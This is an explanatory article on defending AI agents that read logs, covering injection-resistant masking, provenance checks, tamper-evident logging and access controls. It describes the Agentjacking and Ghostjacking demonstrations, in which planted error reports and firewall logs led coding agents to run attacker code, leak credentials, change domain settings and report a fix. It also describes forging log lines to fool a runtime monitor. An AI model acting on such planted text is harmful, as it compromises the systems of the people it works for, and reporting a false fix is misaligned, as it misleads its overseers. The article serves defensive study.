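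3. AIOpsShield collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, allowing for changes of case and for base64, a common way of encoding text. An outsider can write to any field where the marker turns up.
4. It derives a template for each type of record that contained the marker, so that it can find the same field in later records.

This is a form of taint analysis, the search for data that an untrusted party could have influenced.

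In the paper's worked example, the setup program sends a social network a request to unfollow a nonexistent user, with the marker as the username. The lookup fails, and the service logs a warning that ends "User: CANARY is not registered", where CANARY is the marker. A language model then writes a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, that keeps the fixed wording and picks out four variable parts.

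| Part | Value in the example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 1 June 2025, 08:51:02 | Shown to the agent |
| Exception type | ServiceException | Shown to the agent |
| Error code | SE_THRIFT_HANDLER_ERROR | Shown to the agent |
| Username | CANARY | Masked, because the marker appeared here |

An expression that matches the word CANARY might not match what a real attacker types. AIOpsShield therefore makes five versions of the record, each with a different random string of printable characters in place of the marker, and prompts the model for one expression that matches all of them. It then tests the expression. If the expression fails to match a record or pick out the marker, AIOpsShield sends the error back to the model, which tries again. For records in a strict format such as JSON, ordinary code derives the template and the model only names the fields.

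Once the agent is working, AIOpsShield sits between it and the telemetry. Whenever the agent requests records, AIOpsShield compares them with the templates and swaps each untrusted value for a label and a number. If a visitor later tries to unfollow somebody called tulipfan, the agent reads:

```
User: User#12 is not registered
```

Each value gets the same label in every record and every investigation. Without seeing the name, the agent can still work out that one username caused three hundred failures. The stored records are unchanged, so an engineer can look up the name.

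### The three assumptions and the test results

Pasquini and colleagues' method depends on three assumptions about IT operations. The first is that the application can produce only a fixed set of telemetry, which the defender can list before deployment. The second is that telemetry has enough structure for software to split it into parts. The third is that text from users contributes little to diagnosing a fault, so the agent can do without it.

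The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the online shop and 12 for the hotel-booking site. The team then repeated the attacks that had succeeded about 90% of the time, and none succeeded, because AIOpsShield masked every planted text before the agent saw it. This result doesn't depend on the model's judgement, which is an advantage over asking the model to be careful. It is less surprising given that the defence found its fields with the attack tool's own crawler and request generator, and so searched the same entry points that the attack used. The experiment shows that masking works on fields the setup has found, but it is weak evidence about how many fields the setup misses.

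To measure how much masking reduces an agent's success rate, the team ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 on 12 tasks with no attacker, three times each with masking and three times without. It completed 18 of 36 runs without masking and 17 of 36 with it, a difference the team reasonably regards as noise. But the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks can't reveal any harm from masking. The 12 tasks also cover only two faults, a wrong port number and an unregistered database user. Both are internal to the system, and nothing a visitor typed would help to explain them. The result supports masking for faults of this kind, but there are too few runs to exclude a loss of ten percentage points, and the tasks don't cover faults that a particular input triggers.

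### What the templates can miss

The defence covers only the entry points that the setup exercised. Many requests leave no text behind. In the attack experiments, the same request generator produced about five tainted entries per hundred requests on the shop and 75 on the social network. Setup may never trigger a record that the shop writes only when a payment provider times out, or one that a nightly job writes about text somebody submitted a week earlier. The search could also miss the marker if software shortens or hashes a value before logging it.

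Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage here, because the defender has the source code and an outsider knows at most as much. That is a fair reason to check the crawler's list against the code, but it gives less assurance that the defence will succeed, since an attacker needs only one field that the defender missed. The first assumption may also stop holding when a new release adds a log message that no template covers, so the operator would need to repeat the setup with each release.

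Templates can also be wrong, because they are generated by a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to work for all inputs. The paper recommends that people check the expressions, and accepts that some records may have no structure that a template could capture. In all these cases the design fails open, so a record that matches no template goes to the agent unmasked. An operator could withhold unmatched records instead, but an unfamiliar message is often the best clue to a new fault.

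A marker also reveals only copied text. It can't show that a visitor's request caused a particular error code, or that a thousand requests raised the error rate. The error code in the failed-lookup record counts as trusted, although a visitor can produce it at will. Masking stops outsiders from writing sentences for the agent to read, but they can still create misleading patterns of events. According to the paper, masking also offers no protection against an attacker who can poison the agent's other inputs, for instance by getting a malicious tool into its toolbox.

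### When masking is acceptable

Diagnosing a fault rarely requires the text that visitors entered. If a database has run out of connections, masking the usernames in the failed requests does not make the fault harder to diagnose.

There are exceptions, and the tulip record could be one. Suppose a newsletter links to the deleted page and the rate of 404 errors jumps. With the path masked, the agent sees several hundred requests for something like URL#7. It can report that they are all for one address, but not that the club should restore its tulip page. Crashes caused by a specific input, such as a name with an unusual character, present the same problem.

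A partial remedy is to show only values from a closed list. The club's server could compare each requested path with the pages the site has or once had, display the matches and mask everything else. Any path the agent read would then be one the club had chosen, such as "/plants/tulips". A visitor could still choose which of these paths to request, but couldn't write a sentence of their own.

Security investigations are different because text written by strangers is often the evidence. The requested path can show which weakness an intruder was probing, and the usernames in failed logins can show whether someone is guessing at random or using a stolen staff list. Masking this text can also remove signs that would alert an agent to an attack. The agent that Pasquini and colleagues tested often recognised ordinary injection commands as malicious, which it could hardly have done if neutral labels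 had replaced them. The researchers expect their attacks to work against AI-driven security operations centres too, but their defence would work less well there because its third assumption doesn't hold.

So masking suits an agent that repairs services, as long as a person can open the original record when the masked one isn't enough. A security team can use masked records for routine counting and sorting, but a person or a system has to read the original text before the team closes a case.

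### Provenance written inside the text

A label stating where text came from is unreliable if others can change it, as the web's Forwarded header shows. When a request passes through proxies, the server sees only the last proxy's address, so the header lets each proxy add the address it received the request from. Petersson and Nilsson (2014) warn in *Forwarded HTTP Extension*, the standard that defines the header, that it "cannot be relied upon to be correct", because every machine on the route can change it, including the client that made the request. A server can keep a list of proxies it trusts, but it still can't trust entries added before the request reached them. Only the entry added by the server operator's own proxy is worth much, and only if nobody could tamper with the connection between that proxy and the server.

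Agents have the same problem. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured it by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking and office tasks while planted text tries to divert them. No model ran during the study. A monitor read each recording and flagged a bank transfer to payee p when

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known(p)

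where ◆ means "at some earlier point". In words, it flagged a transfer to anyone who had not previously appeared as a sender or recipient in structured account data. A similar rule flagged emails to people who were not in a directory.

This check was useful on the original recordings. It raised false alarms on 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for a rule that flagged every transfer, though it detected only 70.0% of successful attacks, compared with 79.2% for that rule. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the false-alarm rates are rough.

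The researchers then added one line to the text of each flagged run, naming the attacker's account or address. When the line was formatted like a directory entry, or like a quoted or forwarded one, the monitor treated the attacker as a known contact in 94% of 403 banking runs and 99% of 203 office runs. Naming the account or address in an ordinary sentence never had this effect. The monitor treated text formatted like a directory entry as if it came from the directory, even though anyone can copy that format.

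Anyone can copy the layout of a log entry. If the software around an agent attributes text to a server because it begins with a timestamp and a service name, a visitor can make their own text look like the server's by starting it the same way. A label such as "verified by the security team" is just as unreliable if it is in a field that outsiders can fill.

### Binding results to calls

Kekatos and colleagues found that it did not help to accept provenance only from tool results and ignore everything in ordinary messages. The office rule already had that restriction and still failed 99% of the time, because the planted line was a forged tool result.

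Under a stricter rule, the monitor counts a payee as known only if the agent issued a lookup and the name came back in the response to that lookup. A forged result matches no outstanding call, so the monitor ignores it. With this rule, the forgeries succeeded in none of the runs, and the monitor flagged as many attacks and as many harmless runs as before.

The weaker and stricter rules gave identical results on recordings without forged lines. An operator who tests a provenance check only on normal traffic therefore cannot tell whether a single forged line would defeat it.

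The surrounding software has to bind each result to its call, since the model receives both as text. The software gives each call an identifier, keeps a list of unanswered calls, and delivers a result only if its identifier matches one of them. It can then label the result with the tool's name, taken from its own list rather than from the reply. The identifier has to be sent outside the result's content, so that text in a log can't affect it.

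Binding also prevents errors caused by genuine, unaltered tool results that reach the wrong task. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of misdelivery. In its example, an agent that should cancel order 2941 receives the status of order 1837 and cancels order 1837 instead. Across eight models, three agent frameworks and seven kinds of task, including security and cloud operations, an average of 64.9% of trials ended in a wrong and lasting change. Model averages ranged from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Models that resisted injected commands could still make these errors. In one comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made them without an explicit malicious instruction but made none when the researchers added one.

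An agent investigating two incidents at once could go wrong in this way if it asked about a broken server and received a healthy server's logs. This can happen without an attacker. Zhi and colleagues cite a flaw, disclosed in 2026, that could make a widely used toolkit for connecting models to tools send correct responses to the wrong client. When they bound results to call identifiers, the misdelivered results never reached the agent, the errors disappeared, and no legitimate action was blocked. They tested this only with GPT-5.5, on email and file-sharing tasks.

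Binding establishes that a result came from the log store in answer to a particular query, but the hardest part of the problem for logs is finding out who wrote the text inside that result. When an agent requests the last hour of 404 errors and the log store returns the tulip record, the result is genuine and still contains the visitor's text. Kekatos and colleagues state that their rule gives no protection if an attacker compromises the tool being queried. With a public web server, an attacker doesn't need to compromise the tool, because the log store returns text written by strangers in normal operation. Identifying who wrote the browser name still requires a label from the recorder or a template like AIOpsShield's.

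*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes that the harness, meaning the code that runs between a model's calls, attach a source label to each piece of content when a tool returns it. Its test version recorded the source, the trust level and the call that produced the content. In 120 runs with deliberate faults, 20 of which involved forged provenance inside tool output, the full records exposed 98.3% of the faults. OpenTelemetry's current format for tracing agents, which has no field for how far a source is trusted, exposed 23.3%. The faults were chosen to match what the paper's records capture, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Without the links from each piece of content back to its sources, the share of faulty runs in which the step responsible could be identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The added time was under a tenth of a millisecond for a typical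 record.

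## Integrity: detecting records that were altered or deleted

Knowing who wrote a record is little help if somebody can later edit it without being detected. Intruders have good reason to try, since the log shows what they did. Ma and Tsudik note in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that an experienced attacker often targets the logging system first.

Cryptography can provide tamper evidence, which lets an auditor detect that a file was deleted, but it can't stop a person who controls the disk from deleting the file.

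### Chaining records together

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a long random input from its hash.

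If an operator hashed every record separately, an intruder could delete a record together with its hash and leave no gap. A hash chain prevents this by making each value depend on all the earlier records:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the i-th record, H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose the garden club's server records four events one morning.

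| Record | Event | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 09:12, an administrator logs in | h₁, from h₀ and m₁ |
| m₂ | 09:13, a guest account gains administrator rights | h₂, from h₁ and m₂ |
| m₃ | 09:14, a visitor requests the missing tulip page, with a false claim in the browser-name field that staff are running a security test | h₃, from h₂ and m₃ |
| m₄ | 09:15, a backup finishes | h₄, from h₃ and m₄ |

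An intruder later edits m₂ so that the guest account appears to have gained nothing. When an auditor recomputes the chain, the new h₂, h₃ and h₄ don't match the stored values. Deleting m₂ or swapping it with m₃ would also cause a mismatch.

If nobody alters the log, all four records verify, including the stranger's false claim in m₃. The chain covers both that claim and the time recorded beside it, so the check would fail even if a well-meaning administrator deleted the claim from the stored record.

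### Keys that change after every record

Anyone can compute a hash, so after editing m₂, the intruder can recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄ and store the new values. The auditor will then notice only by comparing the stored h₄ with a copy of the original from somewhere the intruder couldn't reach.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from data and a secret key, and nobody can produce the right tag without the key. The server can store a tag for each chain value, but it needs the key to compute them, so an intruder who takes over the server gets the key too.

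Cryptographers worked out an answer in the late 1990s, which is to change the key after every record and destroy the old one:

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

Before logging starts, the server shares k₁ with a trusted machine elsewhere. The server then tags h₁ with k₁, computes k₂, and erases k₁. After the fourth record it holds only k₅. An intruder who breaks in at that point can compute k₆ and every later key, but can't run the hash function backwards to get k₂, so can't make a valid tag for an edited m₂. The trusted machine still has k₁, so it can derive all the keys and check all the tags.

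This is called forward security. Bellare and Yee developed the theory for shared keys and applied it to access logs in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001, first version 1998). In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey combined evolving keys with a hash chain. They also encrypted each entry with a key derived from its authentication key, so that an intruder couldn't read the earlier entries either.

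The server has to erase every copy of each old key. A backup or a snapshot of the server's memory that contains k₂ would let an intruder forge every record from the second onwards. An intruder who arrives after the server has written m₄ but before it has replaced k₄ can still rewrite m₄.

Schneier and Kelsey treated a correct tag on the latest chain value as verifying all the earlier entries, but Ma and Tsudik found a way around this check. Suppose the intruder, holding k₅, edits m₂, recomputes the chain, and lets the server write a fifth record with a valid tag. The stored tag for h₂ no longer matches, but an auditor who checks only the last tag won't notice. The trusted machine can check the earlier tags once it has the whole log, but until then the edited version may pass as genuine.

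Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that nothing protects entries written after the takeover, since the intruder then controls what the machine records. They also said that the problem doesn't arise if the machine has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one, because it can send each entry there as it is written. The club's collector does roughly this. Evolving keys are therefore most useful for devices that are often offline and for records still waiting to leave the server. Once the records are in a central store, the club has to guard against tampering by whoever runs the store.

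### Merkle trees and the 20-hash proof

A chain is also slow to check. To show that one record belongs to a log, the store has to supply every later record as well, so that the auditor can recompute the chain up to a value the auditor already trusts. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put the cost at 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their alternative builds on the Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, until one value is left. For the club's four records it looks like this:

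```
          root
         /    \
       ab      cd
      /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d
     |    |  |    |
     m1   m2 m3   m4
```

The letters a to d are the hashes of the four records, ab is the hash of a and b joined, and the root is the hash of ab and cd. The store signs and publishes the root.

To prove that m₃ is in the log, the store sends the auditor m₃ and two hashes, d and ab. The auditor hashes m₃ to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, m₃ is in the log as the store received it. Changing m₂ would change b, ab and the root.

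Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one hash to this inclusion proof, so the proof for a log of n records needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For about a million records, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash. The complete proof from Crosby and Wallach's prototype, for a log of 80 million events, took 3 kilobytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere.

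An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. A dishonest store could alter or delete old records and sign a new root, so auditors also ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the new version contains all the old records, unchanged and in the same order. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives the example of a log that grows from four entries to seven. The proof is a single hash covering the three new entries. The auditor combines it with the old root, and the result should match the new root. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

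The store can still show different versions to different people, each consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until some further mechanism deals with this. Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who receives a signed root pass it on to auditors, who compare the roots. They also point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. A company therefore gains very little from buying a tamper-evident store if it never runs the checks.

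Certificate Transparency also shows that a record's inclusion in a log proves little about whether its content is true. A certificate certifies that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. Certification authorities sometimes issue one to the wrong party, and the log accepts it like any other, so the website's owner has to watch the log for certificates that nobody there requested.

### Signed logs in use

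Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, because the same key creates and checks it. With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key and everyone else checks with a public one, so an analyst, or the software around an agent, can verify records without being able to forge them.

*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) adds signatures to syslog, a long-established way of sending log messages between machines. The signer periodically sends a special message containing the hashes of a run of earlier messages, the number of the first one, and a signature covering all of this. The collector compares the hashes with the messages it received, and a missing message shows up as a gap in the numbering. The signer doesn't have to be the program that wrote the messages.

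Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in a customer's cloud account, lets customers check its logs file by file. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service hashes every log file it delivers and, once an hour, delivers a signed "digest" file that lists those hashes. Each digest also contains the signature of the previous one, linking the digests in a chain. Switching the feature on only makes AWS produce digests, so the customer has to run a command to check the logs. The command starts with the newest digest and works backwards, reporting any file that has changed or disappeared.

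### What a valid signature establishes

If the club signs its log and the signature verifies, then the holder of the signing key recorded these bytes and nobody has changed them since. This is strong evidence that nobody tampered with m₂ later. It also helps with m₃, because an investigator can be confident that the false claim arrived at 09:14 and that nobody planted it in the file a week later.

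The server's signature covers the whole log line, including any text a visitor supplied, so it doesn't show who wrote a particular field or whether the field is true. AWS says that a validated file lets a customer assert that particular credentials performed a particular action. This doesn't establish who used the credentials, which may have been stolen.

The wording an agent's developers use to report the result to the model also matters. If the software labels m₃ "verified", a model could easily take that as support for the claim about a security test. The label "unchanged since the web server recorded it" is longer but accurate.

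All of this assumes that the recorder logs events accurately. Kelsey and colleagues note that whoever controls a private key "can sign anything it pleases". An intruder who takes over the server before 09:13 can stop it from recording m₂, and the remaining records will still form a valid chain. Schneier and Kelsey describe how an intruder could also leave the real break-in out of the log and record a phony one hours later. A model asked for a timeline would then date the attack wrongly, even though the log had passed every test. Only evidence from outside the server, such as data from a separate network sensor, could correct the error.

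### Records that are missing

The newest records are the easiest to delete and the most likely to show the break-in. Suppose the intruder deletes m₃ and m₄ from the club's server. The two remaining records still form a valid chain with valid tags. The intruder can't add a convincing third record without the erased key k₃, so the log appears to stop at 09:13. The trusted machine can't tell whether records were deleted or nothing more was logged unless it knows how many records to expect.

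Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack, and they found that both designs from the 1990s were vulnerable to it. They prevent it by folding each new tag into a single running tag for the whole log and erasing the separate ones. An intruder who removes m₃ and m₄ would then need the running tag as it stood after m₂, which no longer exists unless a backup contains it. But checking one record then requires checking them all. Keeping the separate tags as well would make the attack possible again, unless the operator uses a more elaborate version of the scheme.

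An easier remedy is to record when nothing happened. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that the service delivers a digest every hour even if there was no activity, so a quiet hour looks different from one whose records were deleted. But digests can also be missing without anyone having deleted them. A badly configured storage policy can block them, and AWS produces none for log files delivered while validation or logging is off. An administrator may have turned either off for maintenance, or an intruder may have done so to avoid leaving a trail, so missing digests show only that the period needs investigating.

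Write-once storage prevents deletion rather than just detecting it. Schneier and Kelsey suggest optical disks that a machine can write to only once, or a paper printout, and mention that the astronomer Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. If software enforces the write-once rule on ordinary disks, an insider with full control of the machine may be able to bypass it. Write-once storage also keeps everything written to it, so the stranger's text in m₃ becomes permanent.

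Attackers can add records instead of removing them. In the syslog design, messages wait in a queue until their signatures arrive, and Kelsey and colleagues warn that a flood of messages can push genuine ones out of the queue before the collector has checked them. An attacker can also hide a record without breaking the cryptography. Ten thousand requests for the tulip page will produce ten thousand records that verify, and these may crowd m₂ out of the batch that the model reads.

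A model usually sees only the results of a search, and a dishonest or faulty store could return fifty genuine records while leaving out the one that matters. Inclusion proofs for the fifty wouldn't reveal the omission. Crosby and Wallach's Merkle aggregation partly solves this. The store tags each record with attributes, such as "permission change", and includes a summary of them in the hash of each branch of the tree. An auditor can skip any branch whose summary shows no permission changes, and so can confirm that the search returned every match. This works only for attributes that the operator chose in advance, and it can't help if the agent searched for the wrong thing.

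### From the signed bytes to the model's context

A signature covers exact bytes, but a model rarely reads those bytes. Between the club's server and the model, other software splits m₃ into fields and may rewrite the date, drop empty fields or mask the browser name. These changes are legitimate, but after any one of them the original signature can no longer be used to check the text in the model's context.

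The syslog standard forbids changing messages in transit. Kelsey and colleagues warn that a relay that alters or shortens a message makes the verification mechanism useless, and that relays may cut messages longer than 2,048 bytes. An outsider who requests a very long web address may therefore produce a record that a relay cuts and that then fails verification. Because failed checks can have harmless causes like this, analysts will probably start to ignore them if they happen often.

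CloudTrail's standard command has a similar limit. AWS says the command checks log files only where CloudTrail originally delivered them, and can't check copies downloaded to a local disk. If a company loads its logs into a search index for an agent to query, the command can report that every file is valid even when the index doesn't match those files. Customers can build their own tools to check copies.

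An operator can narrow this gap by keeping the original bytes and verifying them before parsing. The parser can then sign its output together with the original's hash and its own version number. An auditor who doubts what the model read can fetch the original, rerun the same version of the parser and compare the results. This adds another key holder whom everyone has to trust, the parser's operator, and incorrect output from a faulty parser will still carry a valid signature.

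Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend hashing the snippets that an application retrieves for a model, to detect unexpected changes. This catches edits made after the first hash, but not a snippet that was already misleading. They also suggest comparing the raw text with its Unicode-normalised form. Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, often allows several encodings of text that looks the same on screen, and normalising reduces them to one. A large difference between the two can reveal hidden characters, which a model would receive but a person reading the record wouldn't see. The operator needs the raw text for this comparison and for checking the signature.

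Verification may also come too late for an agent. One of the syslog standard's sample configurations aims to have messages signed within five minutes, and CloudTrail delivers its digests hourly. An agent as fast as Property Finder's could finish its work before a digest was available to check. Kelsey and colleagues advise against assuming that a message is authentic before checking its signature. An operator who follows that advice has to make the agent wait for the check, or at least hold back its repairs until then. Otherwise the agent relies on the security of the connection and the limits on who can write to the store, and the signatures help only the people who investigate afterwards.

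## Access: who can write to a log and who can read it

A signature protects a record once it is in the store, but it doesn't limit who can put one there or who can look at it afterwards. Those limits come from access controls, which have to deal with three kinds of access:

- Direct write access is the ability to submit a record to the store or edit one already there. Administrators, collectors and an organisation's own services normally have it.
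- Indirect write access belongs to anyone whose actions make some other program write a record. The visitor who asked for the tulip page had it, and so does anyone who mistypes a password.
- Read access is the ability to retrieve records. An agent needs it to work, and anything the agent can read may end up in its answers.

Administrators can list who has direct write access and who has read access, and can withdraw either. Nobody keeps such a list for indirect write access, because an organisation gives it to the whole internet by running a public website. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) quotes an adviser, Jeff Brown, who lists many security records this affects, including firewall logs, intrusion alerts, error trackers, fraud alerts, support tickets and the mailboxes where people report phishing.

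### OpenClaw: an assistant that reads its own log

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that connects to email, cloud platforms and the user's own machine. It can read its own logs to diagnose problems. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, reported that OpenClaw copied headers (labelled lines sent with a request, such as the browser name) into those logs without sanitising them. If an installation was reachable from the internet, an outsider could insert nearly 15 kilobytes of text this way, or roughly 2,500 words, compared with 70 characters for the Firefox name in the tulip record.

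Kerkhofs's company, Eye Security, planted test text in a sandbox. OpenClaw detected the injection, raised an alert and refused to act. The researchers couldn't make it run commands. OpenClaw's maintainers patched the problem before Kerkhofs published the finding on 17 February. The refusal is encouraging, but it doesn't show how OpenClaw would have handled other wording.

### Agentjacking: error reports from anyone

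Sentry collects error reports from other companies' software. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, the page's code sends Sentry a report with a key that identifies the report's project. The browser needs the key to send the report, so any visitor can find it in the page's code. Sentry therefore made the key public and write-only, so its holder can submit reports but can't read any. This was a reasonable design when only people read the reports, because a fake one would mostly waste an engineer's time.

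In June 2026, the Israeli start-up Tenet Security showed that a fake report can do much more harm when an agent reads it. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls the attack Agentjacking. The researchers used a public key to submit a fake error report that appeared to contain Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the error, the agent fetched the report through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It then ran the attacker's code with the developer's permissions, so the attacker could access cloud keys and code repository passwords.

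The attack worked 85% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to the news site Forkast. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with public keys that would let someone plant a report. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* states that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Telling the agents to ignore the code didn't reliably stop them from running it, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*.

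### Ghostjacking: a blocked request that still did harm

On 9 August, at DEF CON 34, Tenet presented a wider set of attacks called Ghostjacking. The best known involves Cloudflare, whose firewall screens requests before they reach a customer's website. The firewall correctly blocked a hostile request and logged it word for word, including text planted in the browser-name field. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that the text resembled a finding from a security scanner.

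In Tenet's demonstration, an analyst asked an agent to review a request that the firewall had blocked. To resolve the supposed finding, the agent changed the company's domain settings, which let the attacker redirect the company's web traffic and email. It then reported the issue as fixed. The attack worked in nine of ten trials against Claude Code, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, even though the firewall blocked the request every time. The agent could both read the firewall's records and change the domain settings. If it had only been able to read the records, it could only have given bad advice.

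Tenet used direct write access for the other two attacks. Datadog, a monitoring service, issues a key for use in web pages, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys in public. The researchers used one to submit a false alert that led Claude Code to run their code and send out cloud credentials. In the other attack, Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a false report and adopted the planted repair as its own conclusion. A second agent relied on that conclusion and ran the attacker's code.

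| Demonstration | How the text entered the log | Write access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, February | The assistant logged a connection header | Indirect | The assistant detected the text and refused to act |
| Agentjacking on Sentry, June | Tenet submitted an error report with a public key | Direct | Agents at more than 100 companies ran test code |
| Ghostjacking on Cloudflare, August | The firewall logged a blocked request | Indirect | The agent changed domain settings in nine of ten trials |
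| Ghostjacking on Datadog, August | Tenet submitted an alert with a public key | Direct | The agent ran code and sent out credentials |
| Ghostjacking on Sentry, August | Tenet submitted an error report, which Seer read first | Direct | A second agent ran code on Seer's advice |

### How far to trust Tenet's figures

Tenet sells protection against these attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) covers the launch of its product, with $6 million in seed funding, eight days after the Agentjacking post. Tenet argues that such an attack can now be stopped only inside the running agent, where its product works. Readers don't have to take Tenet's word for the weaknesses, because anyone can confirm that Sentry's keys are public.

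Using Cloudflare or Datadog is harmless unless an agent reads the service's records and can act on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but its supporting figures are for how many of these companies use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare arrangement, six of them in the Fortune 500. Similarly, some of the 2,388 organisations with usable Sentry keys may not connect an agent to Sentry.

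The success rate of nine in ten is also rough, since with only ten trials the true rate for that setup could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The result is still surprising because Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never ran a planted command in *LogJack*. The two tests differed in their tasks, the surrounding software and how the researchers wrote the text. *LogJack* used a fixed set of texts, whereas Tenet also demonstrated a method in which one AI session wrote attacks for another and learned from each refusal which wording the target would accept. Tenet's coverage doesn't establish that this method produced the Cloudflare text. Even so, a model's perfect score on a fixed test is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can keep revising the text.

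It is unclear whether criminals have used either technique. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, from another vendor, PointGuard AI, describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests.

### How the platforms responded

Tenet told Sentry about Agentjacking on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter. Callahan reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, Sentry says it can't fix the root of the problem on its side.

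Tenet also sent reports to Cloudflare and Datadog in June. Tenet's researchers told SC Media that they had reported everything and that the platforms had fixed what was fixable before the talk. According to the researchers, the platforms acknowledge a remaining "design reality" that they cannot fix at their end. The articles in SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine include no statement from Cloudflare or Datadog.

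Anthropic patched a separate flaw that Tenet presented in the same talk. Text planted in a document could make Claude Desktop send data past its network restrictions. The patch doesn't address how Claude Code treats text in a log.

The platforms are right that they can't stop strangers from writing to their logs. Sentry has to accept reports from visitors' browsers, and Cloudflare's customers need to know what the firewall blocked. But the platforms choose what their tools return to an agent. Sentry could label every report that arrived with a public key and keep the label outside the text the sender controls. The agent might ignore the label, but the software around the agent could use it to withhold the report or switch off risky tools.

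### Controls on writing and their costs

The most direct control is authenticated submission. The club's collector proves its identity to the central store with a secret key, and the store rejects records from anyone else. This works well for servers, build machines and scheduled jobs. However, someone has to issue and replace the keys, and if a key expires, records can go missing during an outage, when they would be useful.

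A secret key can't authenticate code in a visitor's browser, because the visitor can read any key the page contains. A company can instead have browsers send error reports to its own server, which accepts them only from signed-in users, limits how many each user can send and forwards them with a secret key. The company will then miss errors that occur before sign-in and have another service to maintain. A malicious customer can still sign in and write anything in a report, but the company will know which account sent it.

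Operators can also keep records from public and internal sources in separate stores. An agent that can change systems would read only the internal store, while an agent without such powers would read the public one. This would have kept the blocked request away from the agent that could edit domain settings. However, many faults leave records in both stores, because a visitor's request triggers an error several services further in, and someone then has to match the two sets of records. The separation is also imperfect because internal services often log text that users typed. For example, the social network that Pasquini and colleagues tested wrote usernames into its internal warnings.

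A length limit would have helped OpenClaw, which didn't need to log 15 kilobytes for a browser name. Capping that field at a few hundred characters loses little useful information, but the same cap on error messages may cut off the detail that explains the fault. A cap also doesn't prevent short attacks. A false claim that staff are running a security test fits in the 70 characters that Firefox uses for its browser name.

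Character limits can't keep an ordinary English sentence out of a browser name either. Removing formatting characters is more useful, since Tenet's planted report relied on formatting to look like Sentry's own advice. Filtering characters harms developers whose error messages contain code and users who write in other alphabets. The operator can reduce this harm by keeping the original text in a store that agents can't read, which also preserves the exact bytes for checking signatures.

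Finally, the operator can restrict which records an agent may query. An agent investigating the club's payment page might get only the payment service's records from the last two hours. This reduces how much private data the agent can see and how many places a stranger's text could reach it from. But an agent that can't look beyond the payment service will miss a fault in the database behind it. A narrow query may also help an attacker whose text is within the permitted range, since the Emerging Evaluations Project's attacks worked best when the log collection was small.

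### Why write controls can't keep out every stranger's text

Some log records are created by the actions of strangers. A server records a failed login, for example, when somebody hasn't proved their identity, so it can't require that proof before writing the record. The same is true of a request that a firewall blocks. The operator wants to know what the attacker sent, and the more hostile the request, the more important it is to keep the details.

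Better blocking doesn't help either, because recording the block puts the attacker's text in the log, as happened in the Cloudflare demonstration. Turning off logging for blocked requests would keep the text out, but the operator would also lose the evidence that somebody had attacked the site.

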